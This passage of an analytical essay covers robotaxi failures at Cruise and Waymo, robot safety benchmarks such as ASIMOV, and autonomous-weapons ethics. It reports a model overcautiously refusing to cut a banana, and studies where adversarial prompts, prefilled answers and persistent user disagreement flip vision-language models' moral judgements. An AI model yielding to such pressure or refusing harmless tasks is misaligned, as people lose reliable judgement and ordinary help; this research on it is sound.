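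Koopman, of Carnegie Mellon University, also criticises the car for speeding up earlier, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, while the pedestrian was crossing its lane. It did so because the software correctly predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived, but the extra speed left less time to respond when she came back.

### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software chose between staying put and pulling over. Its choice depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. Exponent's analysis shows how it came to choose wrongly:

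1. The software detected a collision and used its latest tracking data to work out where on the car it had happened.
2. The lidar sensors that supplied these data could hardly see the woman, because the car itself blocked their view. They could see only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane.
3. The software therefore located her beside the car and recorded a side impact.
4. A side impact called for a milder response than a frontal one, so the software chose to stop in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.
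5. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge. The software therefore did not accept the car's position as a stopping place, and drove on.

Exponent found that the car moved because its software wrongly located the person it had hit relative to the car. This was an error in situation assessment. The software had also lost the label "pedestrian", but that made no difference because, when choosing a response, it treated every object that was not a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian.

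Clearing the road after a minor collision is a reasonable rule. A car standing in traffic can cause a second crash or block an ambulance, and San Francisco officials had already complained about Cruise cars obstructing traffic and emergency crews. Most people would also want a human driver to pull over after scraping a bumper. Cruise had a different response for a person in front of the car, which a correct classification would have triggered.

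The rule is harder to defend for side impacts with people, because someone knocked down beside a moving car can end up under a wheel. The software was already treating whatever it had hit as a possible person. Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and found out what had happened before driving on.

The car eventually stopped because the software treated the mismatched wheel speeds as a fault in the car. According to Quinn Emanuel, it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

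### What would have kept the car still?

The car already had enough sensor data to show that someone was underneath. A camera on its left side captured her feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. According to notes from an internal interview, one of them saw a "ped flung onto hood of AV" and could hear the bumps, though Quinn Emanuel could not interview that person to confirm it. A sensor under the car would have provided more direct evidence, but it would have helped only if the software had checked it before the car moved.

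The software also lacked object permanence, the understanding that something still exists when it is out of sight. It had tracked the woman for over half a minute, and she could not have gone far when it lost her, so its failure to see her was evidence about where she was.

Suppose that after such an impact there is a 10% chance that the person is under the car, where the software cannot detect her, and a 90% chance that she is somewhere in view. If the software detects people in view 90% of the time and now finds nobody, then

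P(under the car) = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 53%.

If the sensors detected people 99% of the time, the probability would be 92%. Even if they detected people only half the time, it would be 18%. Software that drops a lost track discards this evidence.

The threshold formula from the first section shows that the car needed little evidence to justify staying still. In a false alarm, the car blocks a lane unnecessarily. In a miss, it drags someone along the road. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should stay still whenever the probability that someone is underneath is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

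A rule to stay still therefore seems the most important thing missing after the impact, because it would have worked despite the poor tracking and the faulty map. But "stay still when unsure" might not have been enough, since nothing in the published analysis suggests that the software flagged the side impact as uncertain. A safer rule would keep the car still after any contact with something that may be a person, until a human has checked. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) similarly proposes that the car wait for remote confirmation before moving. The staff connected within five seconds, so the wait could have been short.

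Such a rule could not have prevented the first impact. To prevent it, the software needed to recognise that a person just hit by a car in the next lane may land in the driverless car's lane.

### The recall

On 2 November 2023 Cruise filed a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers the collision-detection software in 950 driverless systems. It states that an update had corrected the problem and that a car with the new software would have stayed still on 2 October. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the official version filed five days later, describes the defect in the same words. The fault could recur after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path. Neither filing mentions the map error or explains how the new software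 recognises such a collision.

Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles in total. If the estimate is right, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance was about 5% to 40%, so the accident was unlikely but not extremely so.

As with the car's software, the evidence was there in the company's account to regulators, but nobody pointed out what it meant. By the morning after the accident, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Cruise played, or tried to play, a 45-second video to officials and let it "speak for itself". The dragging was visible in one of the video's nine panes, and connection problems probably spoiled three of the showings. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that staff intended to mislead anyone, but called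 the approach fundamentally flawed. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

### Driving past stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be about to cross. In autumn 2025, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove past them. Michigan Public (2025) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation that October after a media report of one case.

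Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to a software release of 20 August, which changed how the cars predicted other road users' actions. The software also had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road.

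This is similar to Cruise's error, since both cars moved to avoid obstructing traffic when they should have stayed still. But Waymo's software correctly identified the bus and stopped for it, without losing track of anything. It then misjudged what the bus was doing. The bus was waiting for children and did not need the car to get out of its way.

Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions, and said the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That ability reduces the danger, but the law requires drivers to stop partly because a child may step out from where nobody can see her. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed an update that stops the software from prioritizing the rule against blocking other vehicles over waiting for a stopped bus.

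It did not end the problem. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Government Technology quotes a letter from the Austin district about a car that passed a bus "while the student was still in the road". According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the district wanted Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure its cars would obey the law.

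In a later case, the software first did what the Cruise car should have done. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils. Its software sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other passenger vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did.

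This case weakens the argument for relying on remote confirmation but does not defeat it. A person under the car would probably be harder to overlook than a bus's signals, and a wrong answer from the remote check is no worse than moving without asking. But the bus's lights and arms were still signalling, so the software could have required stronger evidence before moving off.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to record the violation and report it.

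Other cases also depend on what a place means for drivers. Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), an Albanian news report, says that Waymo recalled cars in June 2026 because a software defect let them enter road sections closed for construction. It also describes an accident that January, when a Waymo car hit a child who came out from behind a parked car near a school. The car slowed considerably before the impact, and the child had minor injuries. Perhaps no sensor on the car could have detected the child sooner, but a hidden child is more likely near a school, which can be a reason to drive more slowly there. NHTSA is investigating that accident separately.

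### Injury rates compared with human drivers

These failures do not show that driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers. The best evidence, from Waymo's cars, suggests that they injure people much less often than human drivers do. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarise the main comparisons.

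| Driverless miles | Comparison | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Human crash rates | 80% lower rate of crashes with a reported injury, 55% lower rate of crashes reported to police |
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims, all drivers | 88% fewer claims for property damage, 92% fewer for bodily injury |
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims, newer cars with driver-assistance systems | 86% and 90% fewer |
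| 56.7 million | Human crash rates by type of crash | Largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at junctions |

The insurance comparison doesn't depend on police records, and it includes a benchmark of newer cars, so the age of the other cars can't fully explain Waymo's advantage. The crash comparison over 7.1 million miles corrected for road type, vehicle type and unreported crashes. Errors in those corrections could change the figures, but only very large ones would remove an 80% difference. The results apply to the cities where Waymo operates and are weak evidence about other companies' cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers every company that files crash reports, but it compares only the mix of crash types, so it cannot show whether driverless cars crash more or less often.

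When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer said that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than human drivers. This may well be true, but it doesn't address the complaint about the buses, because Waymo reported no collisions from that fault and the violations would not have affected its injury rate.

Averages can also hide a rare fault like Cruise's. If the fault causes one collision every 10 million to 100 million miles, a study of 7.1 million miles would probably contain none. But *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports that Waymo's cars had driven 200 million miles by February 2026. A fleet with Cruise's fault would have about 2 to 20 such collisions over that distance. Cruise's chief executive cited the company's overall safety record when he kept its cars on the road after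 the accident. That record was relevant to whether the cars were safer than human drivers on average, but the same faulty software was still running in Cruise's other driverless cars.

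## Household robots and what models notice in a scene

A driverless car mostly has to deal with people, vehicles, signs and lanes, but a household robot may come across a child with a pill in his mouth, a guest with a nut allergy or a soft toy on a hot stove. No programmer could list every such danger in advance, so some developers control robots with a vision-language model, a program that takes in pictures and text and answers in words, and rely on it to recognise what the robot should not do.

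The AI laboratory Google DeepMind has built a series of tests for this ability. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first, the ASIMOV benchmark, named after the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. The paper uses "semantic safety" to mean common-sense constraints that are too numerous to write down, such as keeping a wine glass upright or not pointing a knife at someone.

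### How the researchers made dangerous scenes

Staging many accidents with real people would be unsafe, so Sermanet and colleagues used software to generate fictional ones. They created the benchmark's image portion in five steps.

1. They took random frames from videos of everyday tasks in homes and offices, which robots and people with head-mounted cameras had recorded.
2. A Gemini model suggested a change that would make the scene more dangerous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw.
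3. An image generator edited the frame to match.
4. The Gemini model wrote several contexts for the new picture, with desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions for each.
5. It also wrote rules against the undesirable behaviour, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being.

The same instruction can be right in one context and wrong in another. Cutting off a table leg with a chainsaw may be fine for a construction robot demolishing a wooden structure, but not for a robot butler clearing the dining table. The benchmark gives the model this context in writing, but a robot in a home would have to work it out or be told.

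Another part of the benchmark is based on real injuries from an American database, which collects about 500,000 reports a year from roughly 100 hospitals with emergency departments. Gemini turned reports from 2023 into short written scenes, such as a 68-year-old woman about to stand on a chair to reach a high shelf, and added actions that would raise or lower the risk. A third part consists of ethical dilemmas, some from science fiction.

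People then voted on whether instructions were undesirable. The validation set has 2,273 instructions and 1,140 human labels, while the 2.9 million instructions in the training set have no human labels. The researchers score each model by its alignment rate, the share of cases in which its answer matches the human one.

Sermanet and colleagues noticed that many of the generated instructions sound bad or harmless whatever the picture shows, so they wrote 159 more by hand that a model can judge only by looking at the picture. For example, "Place finger under this" is harmless or dangerous depending on what "this" is.

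### What a robot constitution adds

A robot constitution is a list of plain-language rules that developers put at the start of the model's prompt. The model then has to decide whether an instruction breaks the rules, rather than whether it seems undesirable.

Sermanet and colleagues assembled constitutions from the rules Gemini had written, leaving out rules that repeated or conflicted with earlier ones. They also had a model amend the rules. It invented a situation in which a rule would give the wrong result, rewrote the rule to cover it, and then repeated the process. For example, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which would stop a robot surgeon from operating. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm. The amendment would not help a robot that mistook the surgery for an assault.

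The table shows how often Gemini 1.5 Pro, given different constitutions, agreed with people. In the "adversarial" test, the prompt included instructions to swap good and bad but to strictly follow any constitution provided.

| Constitution | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
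| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The researchers' headline figure of 84.3% is the average in the last row. Most of the improvement comes from the adversarial test, where the model used for comparison had no rules to rely on. In normal use, the best constitution in the table added about four percentage points, and the three words "Do no harm" added almost three. Even the four-point gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers compared 339 constitutions on the same questions, and the best of so many will have scored well partly by luck.

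The better argument for constitutions is that people can read and change them. A factory may want its robots to stop moving when anyone comes near, while a hospital needs them to work among people. One generated rule prohibited robots from touching door handles without adult supervision, and most owners would delete it. But this advantage shrinks as constitutions get longer. The one in the last row has about 298,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel.

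In a live trial over video, the model had to say whether it was acceptable to use a knife on an object on a chopping board. It approved when the object was a banana and refused when it was a hand, because of a rule against harming living things. On other occasions it refused to cut a banana, which it classed as fragile, and an egg, which it classed as living. Refusing to cut the banana was clearly a mistake about the rule's purpose. The model identified the egg correctly, and better vision would not resolve that case because, as Sermanet and colleagues point out, people themselves disagree about using animals for food.

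### From written dangers to video

Later in 2025 the laboratory released a harder version, ASIMOV-2.0. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts: 319 written scenes based on hospital reports, 287 short videos, and 164 pictures that test whether a model stays within a robot's physical limits. In one written scene, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the likely injury, rate its severity and predict how a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother, would change the risk.

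Five people answered the questions about each scene and video, and the researchers dropped items on which the answers differed too much. For the videos, at least three of the five people (60%) had to agree. At least three of five people always agree on a yes-or-no question, so this filter can remove only questions with more than two possible answers.

On the written scenes, the leading models of September 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) correctly identified the likely injury in an average of 92.3% of cases and whether the risk was severe in 88.7%. They were weaker at predicting the effect of an action, where the top score was 74%. When asked to point only to objects that a robot with given limits could handle, models violated those limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

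The results on video matter most for a robot. Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy at recognising risks was 27% lower on video than in text, and GPT-5's was 40% lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell much less. It may be better at video, but Google's models wrote the scenes and generated the videos, which could have given it an advantage.

Noticing a danger is useful only if the robot notices in time. Jindal and colleagues asked models to identify the last moment in each video when someone could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were within 0.75 seconds of the human raters' on average, and within half a second in 56% of the videos. A cup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a kitchen counter to the floor, so errors of this size would often determine whether the robot caught it.

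Google has since released newer robot models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (April 2026) reports that this model follows physical safety constraints much better than its predecessors, and that the company tested it on scenes from ASIMOV-2.0. The latest model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans a robot's tasks and hands the movements over to another model. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that it outperforms both ER 1.6 and other companies' leading models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. It also found the moment of a key event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. These are the company's own results. The timing task differs from the one in the ASIMOV-2.0 videos, so the 0.96-second error does not mean that timing has become worse.

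Alongside ER 2, the company introduced a third benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. It tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Asking for help is perhaps the most valuable of these in a home, where a robot will often lack the facts it needs.

### Moral content in text and pictures

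Betrayal, unfairness and humiliation can make a situation morally relevant even when nobody is visibly injured. Researchers have looked for these mainly in text. Skórski and Landowska found that language models missed less of the moral content in texts than human annotators did.

This suggests that language models' main weakness is not failing to notice moral issues when someone has already put a situation into words. A lower rate of misses is an advantage only if the model is not flagging too much, since a model that called every sentence moral would miss nothing. Recognising a moral situation in a room is also very different from recognising one in a text. Whoever wrote "he mocked her in front of her colleagues" had already identified the mockery, whereas a robot that overhears the remark itself has to work out whether it was mockery or a joke between friends.

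In *MoralCLIP*, Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025) trained a model to recognise moral content in pictures. They started from CLIP, a program that turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. Ordinary CLIP would group a photograph of someone feeding a stray dog with other photographs of dogs, while MoralCLIP is meant to group it with other acts of care, such as helping an elderly person.

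The moral labels come from the Social-Moral Image Database, in which 2,716 people gave 820,525 ratings to 2,941 pictures. Its categories follow moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that traces moral judgements to five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Because 2,941 pictures were too few for the training set, Condez and colleagues trained a classifier on them and used it to label pictures from two large general collections. They used another program to write the captions, choosing one that would describe morally bad scenes accurately, because most captioning models refuse to describe such scenes or tone them down. The final training set had 15,000 pictures, of which only 2,401 came from the database that people had rated.

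Training then minimised a combination of two errors:

total error = (1 − λ) × CLIP error + λ × moral error

The CLIP error is large when a picture and its own caption get dissimilar lists of numbers. The moral error is large when the similarity of a picture and a caption differs from their moral similarity, and λ sets how much this counts. The researchers define moral similarity as

2 × (labels in common / all labels that either has) − 1.

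If a picture is labeled "care" and "loyalty" and a caption is labeled only "care", they share one label out of two, so their moral similarity is 0. The score is 1 if the labels are identical and −1 if they have none in common.

Condez and colleagues report that this improved the recognition of moral content in both pictures and text. But the underlying labels record what people felt when they looked at a photograph, without knowing what happened before or after it was taken. A film still of one actor pretending to beat another would probably get the label "harm". Such labels may be ideal for sorting photographs, but a robot deciding whether to step in needs to know whether anyone is being hurt.

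### How pictures and pressure change a model's verdict

A model that recognises moral content may still judge it inconsistently. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, gave six models the same dilemmas in three forms: as text, as a picture in the style of a computer game that included the text, and as the model's own written description of that picture. The third form shows whether a change in judgement comes from the extra detail in the scene or from the picture itself.

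In one experiment, an action would save some people and sacrifice others, in ratios from 1:10 to 10:1. In text, LLaMA-3.2-90B chose to act with a probability of about 0.1 when ten people would die to save one, and 0.6 when one would die to save ten. With pictures, the probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 at every ratio. LLaVA-v1.6-34B rarely acted in text, with a probability of about 0.1, but almost always acted with pictures. When the models were given their own descriptions of the pictures instead, they mostly made the same choices as in text, so the pictures' extra detail did not cause the difference.

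All six models could read the words in the picture, since they copied them out with over 95% similarity when asked. They may still have paid less attention to the words while deciding. Yang and colleagues compare the effect to fast, intuitive thinking in people, but the choices alone can't confirm this interpretation. Ignoring the numbers is not always a moral failing, since some people hold that one may never sacrifice anybody. But it is hard to defend ignoring the numbers in a picture while counting them in a sentence.

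The models in this study were fairly small or old by the standards of 2026, and the larger of two Qwen models was more consistent. Newer models may therefore do better. The finding still gives developers a reason to test a robot's judgement with pictures, even if the robot has passed the same test in text.

In *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 23 models would keep to a judgement under pressure. They paired real photographs with questions and expert labels, then tried five ways of changing each model's answer without changing the moral facts.

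| Kind of pressure | Average share of judgements that flipped |
|---|---|
| Starting the model's answer for it with the opposite verdict | 62–64% |
| A user who disagrees, up to five times | 58–60% |
| An invented legal, cultural or historical excuse | 41–45% |
| The same kind of excuse as writing inside the picture | 23–27% |
| A tick or a cross on the picture | 12–13% |

The ranges cover questions about personal, interpersonal and societal morality. Overall, 40.3% of judgements flipped. One row covers cases where the start of the model's answer was written for it. Household members usually could not do this, so that row has little relevance to robots at home. Without that row, the average is still about 35%.

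Models differed greatly in how often they changed their judgements when a user kept disagreeing. LLaVA-1.6-7B changed over 95% of its judgements, and InternVL3-38B changed about 14%. All 23 models came from families that anyone can download, so these results may not carry over to the commercial models that control the newest robots.

A robot is sometimes right to change its moral judgment. If someone explains that the child on the floor has just swallowed a battery, it should revise its opinion of the adult holding him. Liu and colleagues intended their excuses to be morally irrelevant, but another language model wrote them, and a few may have included something relevant. A tick in the corner of a photograph is never a reason to change a moral judgment, so the last row is the clearest evidence of a fault, although the effect there is the smallest. Homes are full of writing and symbols, on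 cereal boxes, T-shirts and television screens.

### Finding who can suffer

An earlier proposal, "moral-scene assessment", would have a machine first identify the beings in a scene that can suffer and then look for what could harm them. In a kitchen, it would find the toddler and the dog, then the pan handle sticking out over the edge of the stove and, on the low table, the chocolate, which is poisonous to dogs.

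It is sensible for the robot to identify who might get hurt before it looks for dangers, because whether an object is dangerous depends on who is present. Chocolate on a table is no danger to an adult, and a program that looked for dangerous objects first would either overlook it or raise needless alarms. This order also limits the search, since the robot can ignore most of what it sees once it knows who might get hurt. An error in the first step is serious, though, because a robot that mistakes a sleeping baby for a doll will not look for anything that threatens the baby.

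The procedure also leaves out wrongs that involve no suffering. Someone who reads a flatmate's diary while she is away, or takes a few coins from a grandmother who will never count them, wrongs a person who is not in the room and may never feel anything as a result. McDowell's point about kindness implies that a robot would have to notice more than suffering. Even when someone in the scene is plainly suffering, the procedure does not identify what is going on.

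### An adult holding down a crying child

Suppose a household robot enters a living room and sees a man holding a crying boy of about five to the floor by his shoulders. Moral-scene assessment works well at first. It detects the boy and his distress, and identifies the man's grip as a possible cause. But all of this is equally true whether the man is assaulting the boy, keeping him still to treat an injury, or wrestling with him for fun and the boy has bumped his head.

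| Fact | Assault | First aid | Play | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened just before | A quarrel or a threat | A fall, a burn or choking | Laughter and chasing | Recordings, if the robot was nearby |
| What else the man is doing | Hitting, covering the mouth | Cleaning a wound, pressing on a cloth | Tickling | Camera, if nothing blocks the view |
| What the man says | Threats | Reassurance, a call for help | Teasing | Microphone |
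| What happens when the child says "stop" | The man carries on | He carries on and explains why | He lets go | Camera and microphone, within seconds |
| How they are related | Anyone | Often a parent or carer | Often a relative | Household records, face recognition |
| Their history | Earlier unexplained injuries | A known illness, such as epilepsy | The same game most evenings | Stored recordings, medical records |

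Speech seems the most useful of these, because it can reveal what each person thinks is happening. Knowing the relationship helps less than one might expect, since parents can assault their own children. History could help a great deal, but the robot would need to store months of family life or obtain the child's medical records. Under the theory of contextual integrity, a family that talks freely in its living room has not agreed to such a record, and the record may not be useful often enough to justify keeping it.

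Some invented numbers show how the robot could use these facts. Suppose that in 60% of such scenes the two are playing, in 38% the adult is giving first aid, and in 2% he is assaulting the child. The child now says "stop" and the man does not let go. Let the probability of this be 90% in an assault, 50% in first aid and 5% in play. Then

P(assault) = (0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.38 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.05) = 7.6%.

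First aid is now the most likely explanation, at 80%. Treatment often hurts, and a parent picking glass out of a child's foot has good reason to continue when the child says "stop". A robot with a simple rule to protect anyone who says "stop" would pull the parent away.

The right response depends on how much harm each action would do if the suspicion were wrong. If an unnecessary question does 1/200 as much harm as ignoring an assault, the robot should ask whenever the probability of assault is above 0.5%, so it should have spoken as soon as it came in. If fetching another adult needlessly does 1/20 as much harm, the threshold is about 5%, and the robot should fetch one after the man ignores the child's "stop". If the child is bleeding, pulling the man away could do as much harm as ignoring an assault, which puts the threshold at 50%, far above the robot's estimate.

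"Is he hurt? Shall I call for help?" is a good question because it is useful whatever the man is doing. A father who is treating a wound may want an ambulance, a father who is playing can say so, and an attacker learns that there is a witness. The robot should also ask the child. The man's answer is evidence, but an attacker would also say that everything was fine, and repeating the denial five times adds very little evidence. Even so, most of the models in Liu and colleagues' tests gave way when a user kept insisting.

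Waiting makes sense when a few more seconds are likely to clarify what is happening and do little harm, as when the man is already reaching for a bandage. But if the child cannot breathe, the robot should call an ambulance immediately, because the child needs one whether he is choking on a toy or the man is strangling him. A later section discusses when a home device should report its owners to the police.

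### Would high scores carry over to a real home?

The benchmarks show that leading models can recognise many household dangers. A model that names the likely injury in 92% of written descriptions of unusual accidents is drawing on more than a few memorised warnings. There are several reasons to expect worse results in a home.

Dangers are much rarer in a home than in a benchmark. In ASIMOV-2.0, 94 of the 287 videos (33%) show a realistic injury. If a model correctly classified 90% of both the dangerous and the harmless videos, about 81% of its alarms on the benchmark would be real. With the same accuracy, a robot that watched a home for 16 hours a day in ten-second clips would see 5,760 clips, nearly all of them harmless, and would raise about 576 false alarms a day. The robot could merge the many alarms about the same scene, but even a false positive rate of 0.1% would leave about six a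 day, and a family would probably switch the warnings off.

The choice of scenes also makes the tests easier in one respect. Jindal and colleagues removed written scenes that raters disagreed about and videos where they disagreed about when to intervene. This is reasonable if one wants clear answers to score against, but raters would disagree about cases like the man and the child on the floor, so a high score is weak evidence of how a model would handle them.

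The generated videos also last only five to ten seconds and show an event meant to be visible. In a real living room, a sofa may hide the child, the light may be off, and the cause may have happened in another room ten minutes earlier. Robots may also need smaller, faster models than those that scored best. The two smaller versions of GPT-5 were 17% to 19% less accurate at recognising severe risks.

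Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, argue that tests of rule-following and yes-or-no judgements do not adequately show whether a model understands the hazards around it. Their benchmark has 1,092 tasks based on a single moment and 540 that follow a situation over time. The longer tasks should better predict how a robot will perform in a home, where it has to keep track of a pill that a grandmother dropped an hour ago. But they can't replace testing robots in real homes and recording what the robots miss.

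Developers also rely on safeguards other than the model's judgement. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* presents semantic, physical and operational safety as separate layers, each of which can stop a hazard that the others let through. A robot with a weak grip and slow arms, for example, will do less damage when its model misreads a scene. These physical limits protect people from the robot, but they don't help a child if the robot fails to notice that the child is in danger.

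In its document on ER 1.6, Google DeepMind tells users not to use its robot models where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Looking after a toddler in a kitchen seems to fall under that ban. After the release of ER 2, The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* described such machines as "still far from ready for the home". Graff allows that machines may manage without full moral sensitivity in some limited domains, but a home is not one of them.

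### What people think the robot perceives

Talking with a household robot is likely to mislead people about what it notices. A mother might ask her robot what it would do if her son put a pill in his mouth. It would probably give an excellent answer, since models are good at recognizing dangers that someone describes to them. She could easily conclude that the robot would notice if it happened. But in the living room the robot would have to spot the child, the pill and the mouth by itself, whereas her question mentioned all three. Accuracy drops from text to video in ASIMOV-2.0, and the size of that drop is a measure of how wrong she could be.

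The mistake is dangerous because it changes what people do. If the mother leaves the kitchen for two minutes because the robot is there, her son may be less safe than if she had never bought it. An old man who falls behind the sofa may lie quietly and wait for help, certain that the robot saw him. A robot's body can add to the illusion, because people will tend to assume that a machine with a face looks where the face points. Its camera may actually be in its chest, and its model may be attending only to the laundry.

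People can also underestimate a robot. Someone who thinks of it as a vacuum cleaner may have a private argument in front of it without considering that it has a microphone. Both errors would be less likely if the robot stated its limits at the time, for example by announcing "I am not watching the baby" when a parent leaves the room. To do this reliably, it would have to notice that the parent was leaving and that the baby was there.

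## Telling civilians and surrendering soldiers from combatants

The law of war allows soldiers to attack enemy fighters but not civilians, a rule called the principle of distinction. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that most states have joined, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Anyone unsure whether a person is a civilian must presume that the person is one. The treaty also protects people who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. They are prisoners, people who clearly show that they want to surrender, and people too badly wounded or ill to defend themselves, as long as they don't attack anyone or try to escape.

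Another rule, proportionality, applies even when the target is lawful. It prohibits an attack if the attacker expects the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage.

Someone who picks a target from the air usually can't ask the people below what they are doing, as a household robot could if it saw a man holding down a child. Nobody can undo the attack if the target turns out to be a civilian.

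### Arkin's case for robots

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks autonomous weapons could eventually follow the rules protecting civilians and surrendering soldiers better than human soldiers do. Once someone has given these weapons a mission, they can choose and attack a target without further human intervention.

Arkin's best argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* concerns self-defence. If a car speeds towards a checkpoint and ignores a warning, the driver may be a suicide bomber or a father taking his daughter to hospital. A soldier who waits to find out may die, so he has a strong reason to shoot. A robot can wait, because the army would lose only equipment if it were destroyed. Arkin therefore expects robots to act more cautiously than soldiers when a target's identity is uncertain. They could even take risks to identify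 the target, for example by driving up to the car.

Arkin also argues that robots could carry sensors that soldiers lack, such as radar that sees through walls, and could combine information from many sources faster than a person could. They would feel no anger or fear, like the ideal observer of moral philosophy, though they would know far less. They could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe and ignore the rest. Arkin says this probably played a part when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

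Finally, robots working alongside soldiers could record and report crimes by their own side. Arkin supports this with a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the Surgeon General's Office:

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |

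About 10% said they had mistreated non-combatants, which included hitting or kicking them and needlessly damaging their property. These answers are disturbing and make a good case for independent monitoring. But they mostly describe attitudes, and none of the findings Arkin lists measures how often troops killed civilians because they mistook them for fighters. A robot without anger would not prevent these mistakes if it misidentified people as often as troops do.

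Monitoring also doesn't require an armed robot. A camera on an unarmed vehicle could record the same abuses.

### How the ethical governor checks an attack

Arkin and his colleagues designed a program called the ethical governor to stop a robot from making unlawful attacks, and tested a prototype in simulation. They named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. When the rest of the robot's software proposes an attack, the governor checks it in five steps.

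1. A perception system labels the target, for example as a combatant, and says how certain the label is. The governor compares that certainty with a threshold that people set before the mission.
2. The governor compares the proposed attack with a list of prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the rules for the mission. If the attack would break any of them, the governor blocks it.
3. It looks for an obligation, meaning an instruction from a human commander to attack targets of this kind. Without one, the robot may not fire.
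4. It searches through the available weapons and release positions for a combination that would destroy the target with as little harm as possible to civilians and buildings. The harm it will accept depends on the target's military importance, on a scale from 1 to 5. At level 1 it accepts none.
5. If no option passes, it blocks the attack and tells the operator which rule was the obstacle.

In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because the rules classed cemeteries as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor found a release position for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings, and it permitted the attack even though the people in the taxi might die.

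In both simulations, the perception system had already identified the enemy correctly. The governor needs a good deal of information about the scene before its rules are any use:

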